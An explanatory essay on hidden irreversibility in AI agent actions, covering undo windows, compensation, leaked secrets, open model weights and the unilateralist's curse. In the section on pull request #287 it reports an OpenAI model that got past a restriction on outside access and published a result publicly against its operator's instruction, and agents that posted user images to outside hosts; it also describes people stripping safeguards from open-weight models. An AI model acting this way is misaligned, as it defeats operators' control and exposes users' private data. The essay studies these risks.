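# Hidden irreversibility: information release, self-copying software and chain reactions

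## What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility is the ability to restore an earlier state after an action has changed it. Database designers, international lawyers and environmental economists have each had to work out what that means in practice, and the same question now comes up for AI programs that act without someone checking each step. For example, a company asks an AI agent to update its public website, and the agent mistakenly posts a private list of staff salaries along with the other files. Ten minutes later the agent notices the mistake and deletes the list. The website is exactly as it was before, but anyone who opened the list in those ten minutes still knows what the staff earn.

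An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their side effects, which include writing files, calling other programs and sending messages. The paper separates an agent's working memory, which an operator can always restore to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some changes can be undone. An operator could easily wipe the salary list from the agent's memory, but the people who had read it would still have seen the salaries.

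Whether the agent undid its action depends on what counts as part of the state, who has to restore it, what resources that may take and how soon it has to happen.

Deleting a published file restores the earlier set of files on the server, but it doesn't remove what people have learned from the file. Undoing an action also requires choosing which state to aim for. The United Nations' International Law Commission (2001), in its draft articles on what countries owe each other after a wrongful act, distinguishes the situation that existed before the act from the one that would exist now if the act had never happened. These differ when time matters, as when an owner gets seized goods back after a year but has lost a year's use of them. The commission chose to aim for the earlier situation because working out what would have happened without the act requires guesswork.

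Pols and Romijn (2013) argue in *Irreversible Social Change* that a change is reversible or irreversible only for a particular party, given that party's means. A new law may be irreversible for one citizen but reversible for the government. A 99-year land lease is not necessarily irreversible for the country that grants it, but it will outlast the farmers on the land. In the salary example, the company can delete the file from its own server but not from a reader's laptop. The reader can delete that copy but may not want to.

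Cost matters because many actions can be undone by someone willing to spend enough. The International Law Commission excuses a country from restoring the earlier situation if this is materially impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. The company could perhaps trace every visitor and persuade each one to delete the list, but no amount of money would make them forget it.

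The undo window, *w*, is the time after an action during which restoration is still possible. The detection delay, *d*, is the time between the action and someone noticing its harmful effect. If the repair itself takes time *r*, restoration needs *d* + *r* < *w*. If the first outsider opened the list on the website in the third minute, full restoration was possible for only three minutes, and the agent missed the window by seven. The agent had no sign of this, because the delete button would have worked after ten minutes or ten years, whether or not anyone had opened the list.

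### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns everything an action affected to its earlier condition. Compensation makes up for an effect that remains, as a refund or a correction does. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the sender of an email cannot unsend it once it has arrived, but can follow it with a correction. Similarly, a traveller can cancel a ticket and pay the fee. Everyone concerned may be content with these outcomes, but neither restores the earlier state, because the recipient has read two emails and the traveller has lost the fee.

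Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) worked this out for databases in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. Their everyday example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. By then, the sale may have led the shop to order more stock from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. Cancelling the sale reverses neither, so the shop has to decide whether to cancel the order, whether to keep the customer on the list, and whether to give a refund or store credit. Compensation guarantees only that the records end up consistent. They may still differ from what they would have been without the sale.

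Under the International Law Commission's draft, a country must restore first and then compensate for any damage that restoration does not make good. The commission concedes that restoration is often unavailable or inadequate, so in practice much of the damage is compensated rather than undone. Pols and Romijn illustrate the difference with a borrowed example in which someone who lost a glass of water is given a loaf of bread. The exchange may be fair, but the person is still thirsty. Similarly, the company in the salary example can apologize or raise the pay of anyone who turns out to be underpaid, but neither makes the salaries private again.

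The distinction is easy to miss when software offers both through one button. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen for agents that marks which effects it cannot reverse, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". That illusion comes from hidden irreversibility, in which an action has an effect that nobody can undo, although the action appeared contained or reversible at the time.

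### Three conditions for exact restoration

As part of a scheme for rating agents' tools, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions. An earlier state can be restored exactly only if all three hold at once. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The actor must already be able to restore it without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Any of these conditions can fail without a visible sign.

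Undoing an action can go wrong if the record of the earlier state is incomplete. Suppose the agent's upload replaced an older page, and the nightly backup had saved the text of that page but not the setting that limited it to staff. Restoring the backup would bring the page back but leave it open to everyone. Restoring from a complete record can also do damage if other people have been working in the meantime. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that a second writer had since edited, the later edits were lost. The file then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check against the starting state would not detect the loss.

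An actor can usually restore the old state only on its own systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, reports that payments, messages and records in other organizations' databases often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism. In the salary example, the agent can delete the page from the company's server but not any copy a search engine has stored. The delete command still succeeds, but its confirmation covers only the company's server.

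The hardest of the three to check is whether an outsider has seen the change. Most databases guard against this by stopping other programs from reading a change until it is final. Without that rule, undoing one transaction (a group of changes that the database treats as a unit) means cancelling every transaction that has read its results, then every transaction that has read the results of those, possibly without limit. Korth and colleagues call a transaction "externalized" once another has read its updates. They designed their form of compensation for that situation, where restoring the old values is no longer enough.

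A public website has no such control over its readers. The server's log may show that forty machines fetched the salary list, but not how many of them had a person in front of them, or whom those people told. For the same reason, a command's name is a weak guide to whether its effect is reversible. Zhai and colleagues list creating a file and deleting it as actions that exactly cancel out. That is right on a private disk, but on a public website the commands can be the same and a stranger may have read the file before it was deleted.

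### Four ways irreversibility hides

An action that looks reversible may be impossible to undo because other people have learned something from it, kept copies, or acted in response, or because time passed before anyone noticed. All four problems could apply to the salary list.

Knowledge in other minds is the plainest case, and deleting the information can draw attention to it. Twitter used to notify outside developers when users deleted posts, so that the developers could remove those posts from their own databases. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) points out that archives that can detect deletions can also infer which posts users might find damaging. *Forgetting the Forgotten with Letheia, Concealing Content Deletion from Persistent Observers* (2017) had already described web services that find and hoard deleted posts. It also recounts how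 third parties tracked a *Saturday Night Live* cast member's deletion of racist tweets in 2016 and publicized it. Trying to undo an action can therefore have effects of its own. An onlooker would probably find a salary list more interesting if it disappeared after ten minutes than if it stayed up.

Unlike knowledge, copies held by other people do not fade, and they can exist before anyone has looked at them. GitHub is the most widely used site for storing and sharing code. Its help page *Removing sensitive data from a repository* says that data an owner has deleted may survive in other people's copies of the project, in cached pages and in proposed changes that refer to it. The owner can ask colleagues to clean up their copies but cannot do it for them.

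Software makes many copies without any human decision. Email providers and company security filters often forward suspicious links to scanning services, which often show the links in public reports. In *The Silent Spill*, Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026) examined about six million links from such services, web archives and text-sharing sites, and flagged 12,331 that seemed to expose something private, including 26 live password-reset links. They checked 232 of the flagged links by hand and found 28 false alarms, so the total is somewhat too high, but most of the flags appear to be correct. About 1,800 of the flagged links came from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which still held documents such as invoices after they were no longer needed. If a worried employee had emailed a colleague the link to the salary list, the company's own mail filter could have sent it to a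 public scanner.

Some copied information can be used as well as read. Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run and alter the model. Taking down the download page does not stop the copies people have already downloaded from working.

Other people's reactions are harder to trace because a record of the agent's actions doesn't include them. Suppose one employee reads the list and asks for a raise, and a competitor reads it and makes an offer to the company's best engineer. The engineer leaves, and two colleagues follow. A chain in which one action prompts others to act, and their actions prompt more, is called a cascade. Deleting the file stops new people from reading it but doesn't undo the reactions of those who already have. Courts have faced the same problem. The International Law Commission cites a 1933 arbitration over forests in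 the central Rhodope region, in which the claimant did not get the forests back, partly because third parties had acquired rights to them after the taking and returning the forests would have upset those rights.

A mistake that would have been simple to repair at the start can become impossible to repair if it is discovered late. One example is the accidental publication of access keys, the long passwords with which programs log in to services such as cloud storage or payments. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, scanned GitHub for nearly six months and found that they could detect 99% of new files containing such secrets in real time. A blog summary of their work, *How bad can it git?* (2019), gives the median time from posting to discovery as 20 seconds, with a range from half a second to over four minutes. Ten minutes is a long exposure by that measure, though real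 thieves may be slower or faster than the researchers' scanner.

Owners are far slower. Meli and colleagues found that most leaked secrets stayed up for weeks or longer. The delay looks worse on ordinary websites. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found 1,748 working keys that had been exposed across 9,804 sites for an average of 12 months. When the researchers wrote to the owners, about half of the keys came down within two weeks. This suggests that many owners could act fairly quickly once they knew, and that they hadn't known for much of the year. In the inequality above, *r* was days or weeks, *d* was months, and *w* may have been under a minute.

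### The objection that nothing is reversible

A strict reader may object that nothing can ever be undone. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) states this objection in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*: "All losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can't get that working time back. On this view, even the company's website was never fully restored, because ten minutes had passed and the server's log was a few lines longer.

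This is true, but Sunstein himself considers it unhelpful. A word that applies to every action cannot help anyone choose between two of them. Pols and Romijn require that a definition not make every change irreversible. They also guard against the opposite mistake of calling everything reversible because enough time, energy and money could in principle undo anything. Their test for destructive changes has three parts. The effects must be likely to last at least as long as the affected party does. That party must lack the means to undo them and be unable to get those means. It must also have reason to regard what it has lost as having no substitute.

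Part of the trouble is that the word has several meanings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense. The objection seems to rely on something like the thermodynamic sense, in which time runs only one way. Someone deciding whether an agent may post files unsupervised needs a sense closer to the medical and economic ones, which concern whether the patient recovers and what the recovery costs. Sunstein proposes two uses that survive the objection. One concerns option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The other concerns losses that differ in kind from anything offered in return, such as the extinction of a species. He kept both when he extended the argument to medicine and public health in *Irreversibility* (2010).

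People can still assess which differences remain after a repair and how much they matter. Suppose the file had held a password instead of salaries. The readers would still know it, so in that respect the leak would be just as permanent, but the company could make the password useless by changing it. Demir and colleagues advised site owners to revoke their exposed keys as well as remove them, because revoking a key also makes it useless. Neither step undoes what someone did with the password or key while it still worked, so the company would have to investigate that separately. If nobody had used the password, almost no difference would remain. The salary list has no equivalent of a new password, and what the staff learned about each other in those ten minutes may matter for as long as they work together.

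## A research result and 53 user images posted online by OpenAI's agents

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed two kinds of leak by its AI agents. In July it said that an unreleased model had published a new method for training language models, and in September it said that agents had posted pictures that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. Hosting sites removed most of the pictures at OpenAI's request, but competitors were already using the training method by the time OpenAI withdrew it.

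### Pull request #287

The method came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by Prime Intellect, an AI company that entered the contest, describes a branch that fixes the model and the data and lets contestants change only how training adjusts the model's parameters. The record goes to whoever lowers the model's prediction error to a set level in the fewest training steps.

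Contestants submit their work on GitHub as a pull request, a proposal to change someone else's project. Anyone can read the proposed code, the explanation and any comments. The project's owners either merge the request (accept the changes) or close it. Closing it ends the proposal but normally leaves the page public.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave this contest to a model it had designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions call for a pull request. The model followed the contest's instructions, got past a technical restriction on outside access, and opened pull request #287.

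The request contained a technique called PowerCool. A language model learns through many small adjustments to its numbers, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Large adjustments save time early on but overshoot near the end, so researchers usually finish with a cooldown, in which the rate falls towards zero. The simplest cooldown follows a straight line, so the rate halfway through is half the starting rate. PowerCool follows a power law. In a typical power-law cooldown, researchers raise the fraction of the cooldown that remains to some power *p* and multiply the starting rate by the result. With *p* = 1.2, the rate halfway through is about 44% of the starting rate rather than 50%. This formula is most of the idea, and a competitor could remember it without copying any code.

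OpenAI closed the request quickly, but concedes in a footnote that several contestants had already seen the request and used the approach in their own entries. The records that followed, at 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps, all cite request #287.

The public repository supports this for at least one of them. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI未发布模型在测试中逃出沙箱*, a Chinese news article from the same week, reproduces the credits of request #300, the merged request that set the 2,930-step record. The credits list PowerCool and #287 alongside the contributions of human contestants. Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, produced the entry after Prime Intellect set it to work on the contest. The code behind #287 is dated 8 May, and Prime Intellect announced the record on 14 May, so the method seems to have passed from OpenAI's model to a competitor's in about six days.

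The citations show that contestants took up the method, but not how much it helped them. *Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon* (Nilin, 2026) credits a 3,030-step record to a combination of two other techniques and doesn't mention PowerCool. Prime Intellect's summary of its 2,930-step entry lists about ten settings, and only one, a learning-rate power of 1.2, looks like PowerCool. PowerCool was probably one useful part among several.

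Closing the request changed very little. The page later disappeared, and in July 华尔街见闻 found only a "not found" error. Ordinary users can close a pull request but can't delete one, so GitHub probably had to remove it. The code was still public in the copy of the project from which the model had submitted it, on a branch with "powercool" in its name. OpenAI could presumably delete that copy too, but not the record entries that built on the method. To restore the earlier state, the contest would have to withdraw six records and everyone who had read the request would have to forget it.

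Some of the readers were programs, which makes the undo window harder to predict. Prime Intellect let its two agents read the contest's current pull requests. The agents were good at combining known techniques, but they could not improve on the baseline when the company required them to come up with new ones, so they needed other people's entries to make progress. But neither agent reliably checked for new pull requests once a run had started. Claude found one important technique only because the company restarted it and it then downloaded the latest entries. A pull request that stays up for an hour might therefore have no such readers on one day and several on the next.

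The damage was slight. OpenAI lost a small lead in a public contest and has since published the method's name and general form itself. However, the model's choice to publish did not depend on the result being harmless, and a more dangerous result would have been just as hard to take back.

### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had so far found 53 cases of agents posting users' images to image-hosting sites. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* (2026), agents in the company's research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI expected its review of past agent activity to take months, so the count may rise.

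The agents had posted the images as unlisted links. An image-hosting site leaves unlisted images out of its public galleries but shows them to anyone who has the address. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) describes the links as "not publicly accessible", which is therefore too strong. It also notes that the 53 instances could be 53 users with several pictures each, rather than 53 pictures.

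OpenAI said that the hosting providers had helped it remove most of the images and that it was still working on the rest. Mills (2026) noted in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that some were therefore still public on the day of the announcement. OpenAI dated all of the leaks to before it tightened its research environment in August, so those images had been online for more than three weeks, and possibly much longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI would not say when the agents had posted the images or whether real people appeared in them.

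OpenAI did not notify the users, because it could no longer tell who they were. Before it trains a model on users' data, it removes the account details, and a filter then strips out names, contact details and account numbers. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "our technical approach and privacy policy" prevent it from "reassociating" the images with the people who provided them. OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) already contained a promise not to re-identify users from such data unless the law required it.

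Both obstacles exist to protect users, and they probably made this leak less harmful, because a stranger who opened one of the links would not have found an account name attached to the picture. But the same measure also ruled out help from the affected users. A user who knew about the leak could have told OpenAI that a picture was sensitive and had to come down first, warned the other people in it, or looked for copies on sites that OpenAI had no reason to check.

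The protection is also incomplete. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anonymized data may still carry personal details, according to Constantin. For example, a photograph of a face or a prescription label can identify someone without any account information. A neighbor who saw the picture might recognize the person, but OpenAI would still have no way to contact them.

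A public announcement is a poor substitute for a personal notice. Khaleej Times reports that the affected users had authorized the use of their data, but Mills writes that they had not opted out. Someone who never changed the setting may not know that OpenAI keeps their pictures for training, and so may not realize that the announcement could concern them. OpenAI could perhaps let worried users submit a picture to compare with the leaked ones, without tracing any accounts. But this would help only people who already suspected a leak, and they would have to give OpenAI the picture again.

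### How an idea differs from a file

The images were easier to take back than PowerCool, partly because an image file has fixed contents. A website can compute a short code, or fingerprint, from those contents and search its servers for exact copies. Looser matching can find cropped or resized versions. If only four copies exist and their holders cooperate, all four can be deleted.

An idea has no fixed contents to search for. A contestant who understands PowerCool can write it in different code, change the exponent and combine it with ten other techniques. If every copy of request #287 disappeared, that person could still rebuild the method from memory. Someone who has glanced at a photograph can't reproduce it from memory, but they can remember what it showed, and for a private photograph that knowledge may be the whole harm.

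The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards* for a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or helps someone cause it. If an agent posts true information, its operator has nothing to correct. If the agent had posted a false rumor, the operator could publish a correction, and people who believed the correction would be roughly back where they started.

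Bostrom distinguishes between specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus, and general ideas, which can create a risk even without the details. The users' images are data, and PowerCool is an idea that poses little danger. Bostrom also describes the risk of drawing attention to information that is already available. Naming the hosting sites while some of the images were still up would have created that risk, which made the leak harder to disclose. OpenAI had to tell users enough to understand what had happened without helping anyone find the remaining images.

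How dangerous a piece of information is also depends on what people would have known without it. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an earlier forum post about the same contest, considered whether summarizing contestants' techniques for a wider audience could do harm. The commenter noted that the contest is famous and that competent people and organizations are supposed to know about it already. That argument is weaker for PowerCool, since contestants credited request #287 as their source. Still, PowerCool is a modest change to a standard method, and someone else would probably have found it before long. If so, the leak only brought the discovery forward, and its effect shrinks over time. This doesn't apply to a private photograph, because nobody else was going to take it.

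### What deletion reaches

When a hosting site deletes an image, the link stops working for new visitors. OpenAI could arrange this much, and did so for most of the images.

Copies of an image may also exist outside the host's own servers. Browsers and delivery networks keep temporary copies, called caches, to load pages faster. These usually expire on their own, and a host can often make its delivery network delete a file immediately, but it can't clear the cache on a visitor's laptop. Search engines keep copies too, but they are less likely to have found an image whose address doesn't appear on any public page.

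Archives are a bigger problem because they are meant to keep things. An archive such as the Wayback Machine can remove a page on request, but the person asking has to know the page is there. An unlisted address gives some protection against archiving, but little once someone has shared it. Ramadan and colleagues found many apparently private links in public archives.

Any copies that visitors downloaded are even harder to remove, because OpenAI can ask a hosting company to take down a picture but can't contact an unknown visitor.

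A model trained on the material may also retain some of it. *Training Vision AI Models with Public Data* raises the concern that images stay in AI models after the people who uploaded them have taken them off the web. It cites 2023 work by Carlini and colleagues showing that image generators of the time could memorize and reproduce individual training images. This is more likely for images that appear many times in the training data, so a single unlisted photograph would probably leave little trace. Deleting the original doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive, and researchers have been working on cheaper methods.

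OpenAI had already stored the 53 images for training. Removing them from the hosting sites could at best restore that earlier state, in which OpenAI had copies and may already have used them to train a model. The users had allowed this, or at least had not opted out, so it was not part of the leak. But a user who is told that an image was "removed" may well think that no copies remain.

Deleting pull request #287 would not remove the copy of the code it was submitted from, the later records, the news articles about the method or OpenAI's own description of it. It also would not remove the working notes and logs of about 10,000 training runs that Prime Intellect published from its own agents. Anything those agents had copied from other people's entries is now public in one more place. Future models will probably train on some of these pages.

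### An attempt to make data expire

In 2009 a team led by Roxana Geambasu at the University of Washington tried to make ordinary messages as easy to cancel as a leaked password. They designed a system, Vanish, to make every copy of a message unreadable at a set time, including copies the sender had forgotten about, without having to find and delete them.

Vanish encrypted a message with a key that the sender never saw. It then split the key into pieces and scattered them across a large file-sharing network of strangers' computers, which routinely discarded stored data after about eight hours. Until then, a recipient with the right software could collect enough of the pieces to rebuild the key and read the message. After that, the key no longer existed anywhere, and only the scrambled text of the message remained. A sender could extend the time by having the pieces renewed, eight hours at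 a time.

Researchers from the University of Texas, the University of Michigan and Princeton soon defeated Vanish. They used a Sybil attack, in which one participant joins a network under many false identities. The network treated each identity as a separate computer, so it gave the researchers a large share of the key pieces to hold. They could then keep the pieces instead of discarding them, and rebuild keys that should have expired. Vanish relied on strangers' computers to delete the pieces on schedule, and it could not check whether they had.

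Even if the network had behaved as intended, a recipient could have photographed the screen while the message was still readable. Vanish shortened the time in which someone could make a usable copy, but it could not recall a copy made during that time. It would not have helped with either of OpenAI's leaks, because the agents uploaded ordinary, readable images and contestants had needed well under eight hours of reading to understand PowerCool.

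### How many people saw the images

None of this shows that any stranger saw the 53 images, and there are reasons to think that few did. If the hosting site used addresses with seven random letters and digits, with 62 possible characters in each place (counting capitals separately), there would be about 3.5 trillion possible addresses. Someone guessing at random would need about 66 billion attempts, on average, to find one of the 53. Real sites vary, and links can spread in other ways, but an image that nobody is looking for can easily go unseen. By contrast, the model had put request #287 in front of people who were competing to find better training methods, so even a short exposure was enough.

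The leak of an image was fully reversible if no outsider visited it and no program copied it before the host deleted it. Quick removal makes this more likely. If outside visits arrive at random, at a steady average rate of one every 100 days, the chance of at least one visit is about 1% for an image that comes down within a day and about 26% for one that stays up for 30 days. The posting dates, which OpenAI has refused to give, are therefore among the most useful facts about the leak.

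The best evidence would be the hosting sites' access logs, which could show how often someone had opened each link and whether the visits came from OpenAI's agents, automated scanners or somewhere else. Investigators could also search the main archives and public scanner reports for the 53 addresses, and run image searches for matching pictures. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a log with no visits, because a private download would not appear in any search.

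Partial logs would still help. If they covered 40 of the 53 images and showed no outside visits, then by a common statistical rule of thumb, the true share of visited images among similar ones would probably be below 3/40, or 7.5%. This would be weak evidence about the other 13 if their sites had kept no logs or had ignored OpenAI's requests, since images also tend to stay up longest on such sites. Many websites delete their logs after a few weeks or months, so the evidence for the earliest images may already have been gone by September.

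## Model weights after a leak or release

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers. Applicants had to belong to a research institution, a government agency or a nongovernmental organization and accept a license that ruled out commercial use, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter's account of the episode. CyberScoop reported that Meta reviewed the requests case by case. These restrictions made the model look contained, but every approved researcher could copy the files. A week later someone posted a link to the entire package on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

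The package held four models, the largest with 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up about 130 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other. It has no central server for a company to shut down, and anyone who finishes downloading can become another source. Someone opened a pull request suggesting that Meta add the link to its GitHub page. A person chose to make each copy, whereas self-copying software spreads without that choice.

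Users also put LLaMA on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Meta sent takedown requests, and Vice found that one GitHub copy had gone offline after a notice described it as an "unauthorized distribution". As with OpenAI's leaked images, the requests could get copies removed from a host's servers but not from other people's machines.

Developers built on the model within weeks. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Researchers from several universities made a chatbot, Vicuna, by training LLaMA further on conversations. To respect Meta's license, they at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these differences to LLaMA's weights, which anyone without Meta's approval could get from the torrent.

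### What a company gives up with the weights

Most people use an AI model through its developer's servers, which run the model and send back only the answers. This lets the developer watch for misuse, close accounts, change the model overnight or switch it off for good. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned their accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

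Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without going through the developer, so the developer can't see their requests or cut off access by closing an account. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these means of control when they release the weights.

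A developer can't revoke copied weights the way it can change a leaked password, because the weights work on whatever machine holds them. They don't expire either, so a copy of LLaMA from 2023 will run for as long as someone has a suitable computer.

A license can still restrain some users. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot attached restrictive terms when it released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. A large business would probably obey them because Moonshot could find it and sue, but an anonymous user has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

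A model's size also limits who can run it, at least for a while. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more memory than a home computer has. Many users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, which can monitor them or cut them off. But smaller models catch up. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

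AISI also counts permanence as a benefit of open weights, because nobody can change or withdraw a model that a user depends on. For example, a hospital that has spent a year testing a model can keep using the exact version it tested.

### Altered copies

Developers train open-weight models to refuse some requests, but other people can remove that training. In 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered copies of models from Meta, Google and others. The newspaper's report, carried by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, describes how an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 on its own, in under ten minutes and without special hardware.

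It used free software whose author told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release the year before. Users had downloaded those models 13 million times. The author also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

These figures come from the software's author, who has some reason to make it look popular. They are plausible, since CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common label for such alterations. The number of users must be well below 13 million, because one person can download several versions and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. Many of those users probably just want a model that will write violent fiction or stop lecturing them. The tests also don't show how much the altered models would help an attacker, since a model can answer a dangerous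 question wrongly or repeat information found in any library.

The 90 minutes before a version without safeguards appeared may matter more than the number of downloads. If Google had discovered two hours after the release that Gemma 4 contained dangerous knowledge, and had taken down every official copy at once, that version would already have existed for half an hour. The undo window *w* in the earlier inequality was at most 90 minutes, and few companies could detect a problem, agree on a response and carry it out in that time.

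Google and Meta both rely on what they do before release. Google told the newspaper that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk enough.

### Removing material before training

A model that refuses to explain an attack may still contain the knowledge to do so. If someone removes the refusal, that knowledge is available again. A developer can avoid this by leaving the dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it.

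Moonshot took this approach after Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested K3 shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

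Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training text for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and from the model's reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the material had ended up in both without anyone planning it. Moonshot kept the general programming material.

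The company then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version trained without the removals scored 90.5%. The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so the removals took away less hacking ability than it had gained since that model.

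The removals probably had a limited effect because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find bugs that crash a program can often find ones that let an intruder in. Removing material might work better in a field where the dangerous facts are rarer and harder to infer from other material.

Someone with the weights can also train the missing material back in. This takes data, skill and computing time, so missing material is a bigger obstacle than a refusal that a journalist can remove in ten minutes. But Moonshot's scores are for the model as released, not after such retraining. OpenAI also removed dangerous material from the training data for its open-weight GPT-OSS models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different concern about those models, telling the Financial Times that a model that has never seen such material may be too "naive" to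 notice when someone is using it for harm.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that exceed the most advanced hacking ability already available. This is a reasonable way to judge what a release adds, but it implies that an open model is harmless if it only matches a closed one, even though the closed model's developer can still ban an attacker. The limit also rises whenever a competitor launches a model that is better at hacking.

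Delaying a release has option value because the developer can still publish the weights later. A developer that spends another month on tests can use the results to decide whether to release the model, which it can no longer do if it publishes first. Users go without the model for that month, but this loss is usually easier to make up for than the harm from a mistaken release.

### One releaser is enough

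Each time Meta approved a researcher, it added someone who could end the restriction for everybody. Suppose that 20 groups hold a model's weights and that each has a 5% chance of releasing them. If *p* is each group's chance of releasing, *n* is the number of groups and they decide independently, then the chance that at least one of them releases the weights is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

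Each group is very likely to keep the weights private, but the chance that all 20 do so is only about 36%.

This can happen even if every group means well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that each of the 20 groups studies the question carefully and has a 95% chance of getting it right. The chance that at least one group wrongly decides to release the model is again 64%. The most optimistic group then decides for everyone, however well the other 19 reasoned. A group that is too cautious doesn't offset this, because it only keeps its own copy private.

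The curse is severe here because nobody can undo a release. If the other 19 groups could recall the weights, one group's mistake would last only until they noticed it.

The figure is too high if the groups don't decide independently, for example because they read the same studies and talk to each other. If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 5%. But the groups may hold the weights for years. If 5% is each group's chance per year, the chance of a release within two years is about 87%. For 20 independent holders to have a combined one-year chance of 5%, each holder's chance would have to fall to about 0.26%, or one in 390.

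Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that holders should take the others' views into account, for example by following a majority vote. If each of the 20 groups is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 11 or more are wrong together is below one in a billion. Real groups share many of their mistakes, so the true chance would be much higher. A vote also doesn't stop a thief or a disgruntled employee, and it can block a release that a minority rightly considers beneficial. Giving fewer people the weights protects against all kinds of release, but it keeps out researchers who could have used them well.

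### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political dispute in the United States. The model nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that it had 25 signatories that day. It soon had more than 70, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, and by 3 August it had more than 270.

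Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights create competition and let small companies and universities build on advanced models without training their own. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines without depending on one supplier. The signatories concede that the developer loses control of released weights and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they point out that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

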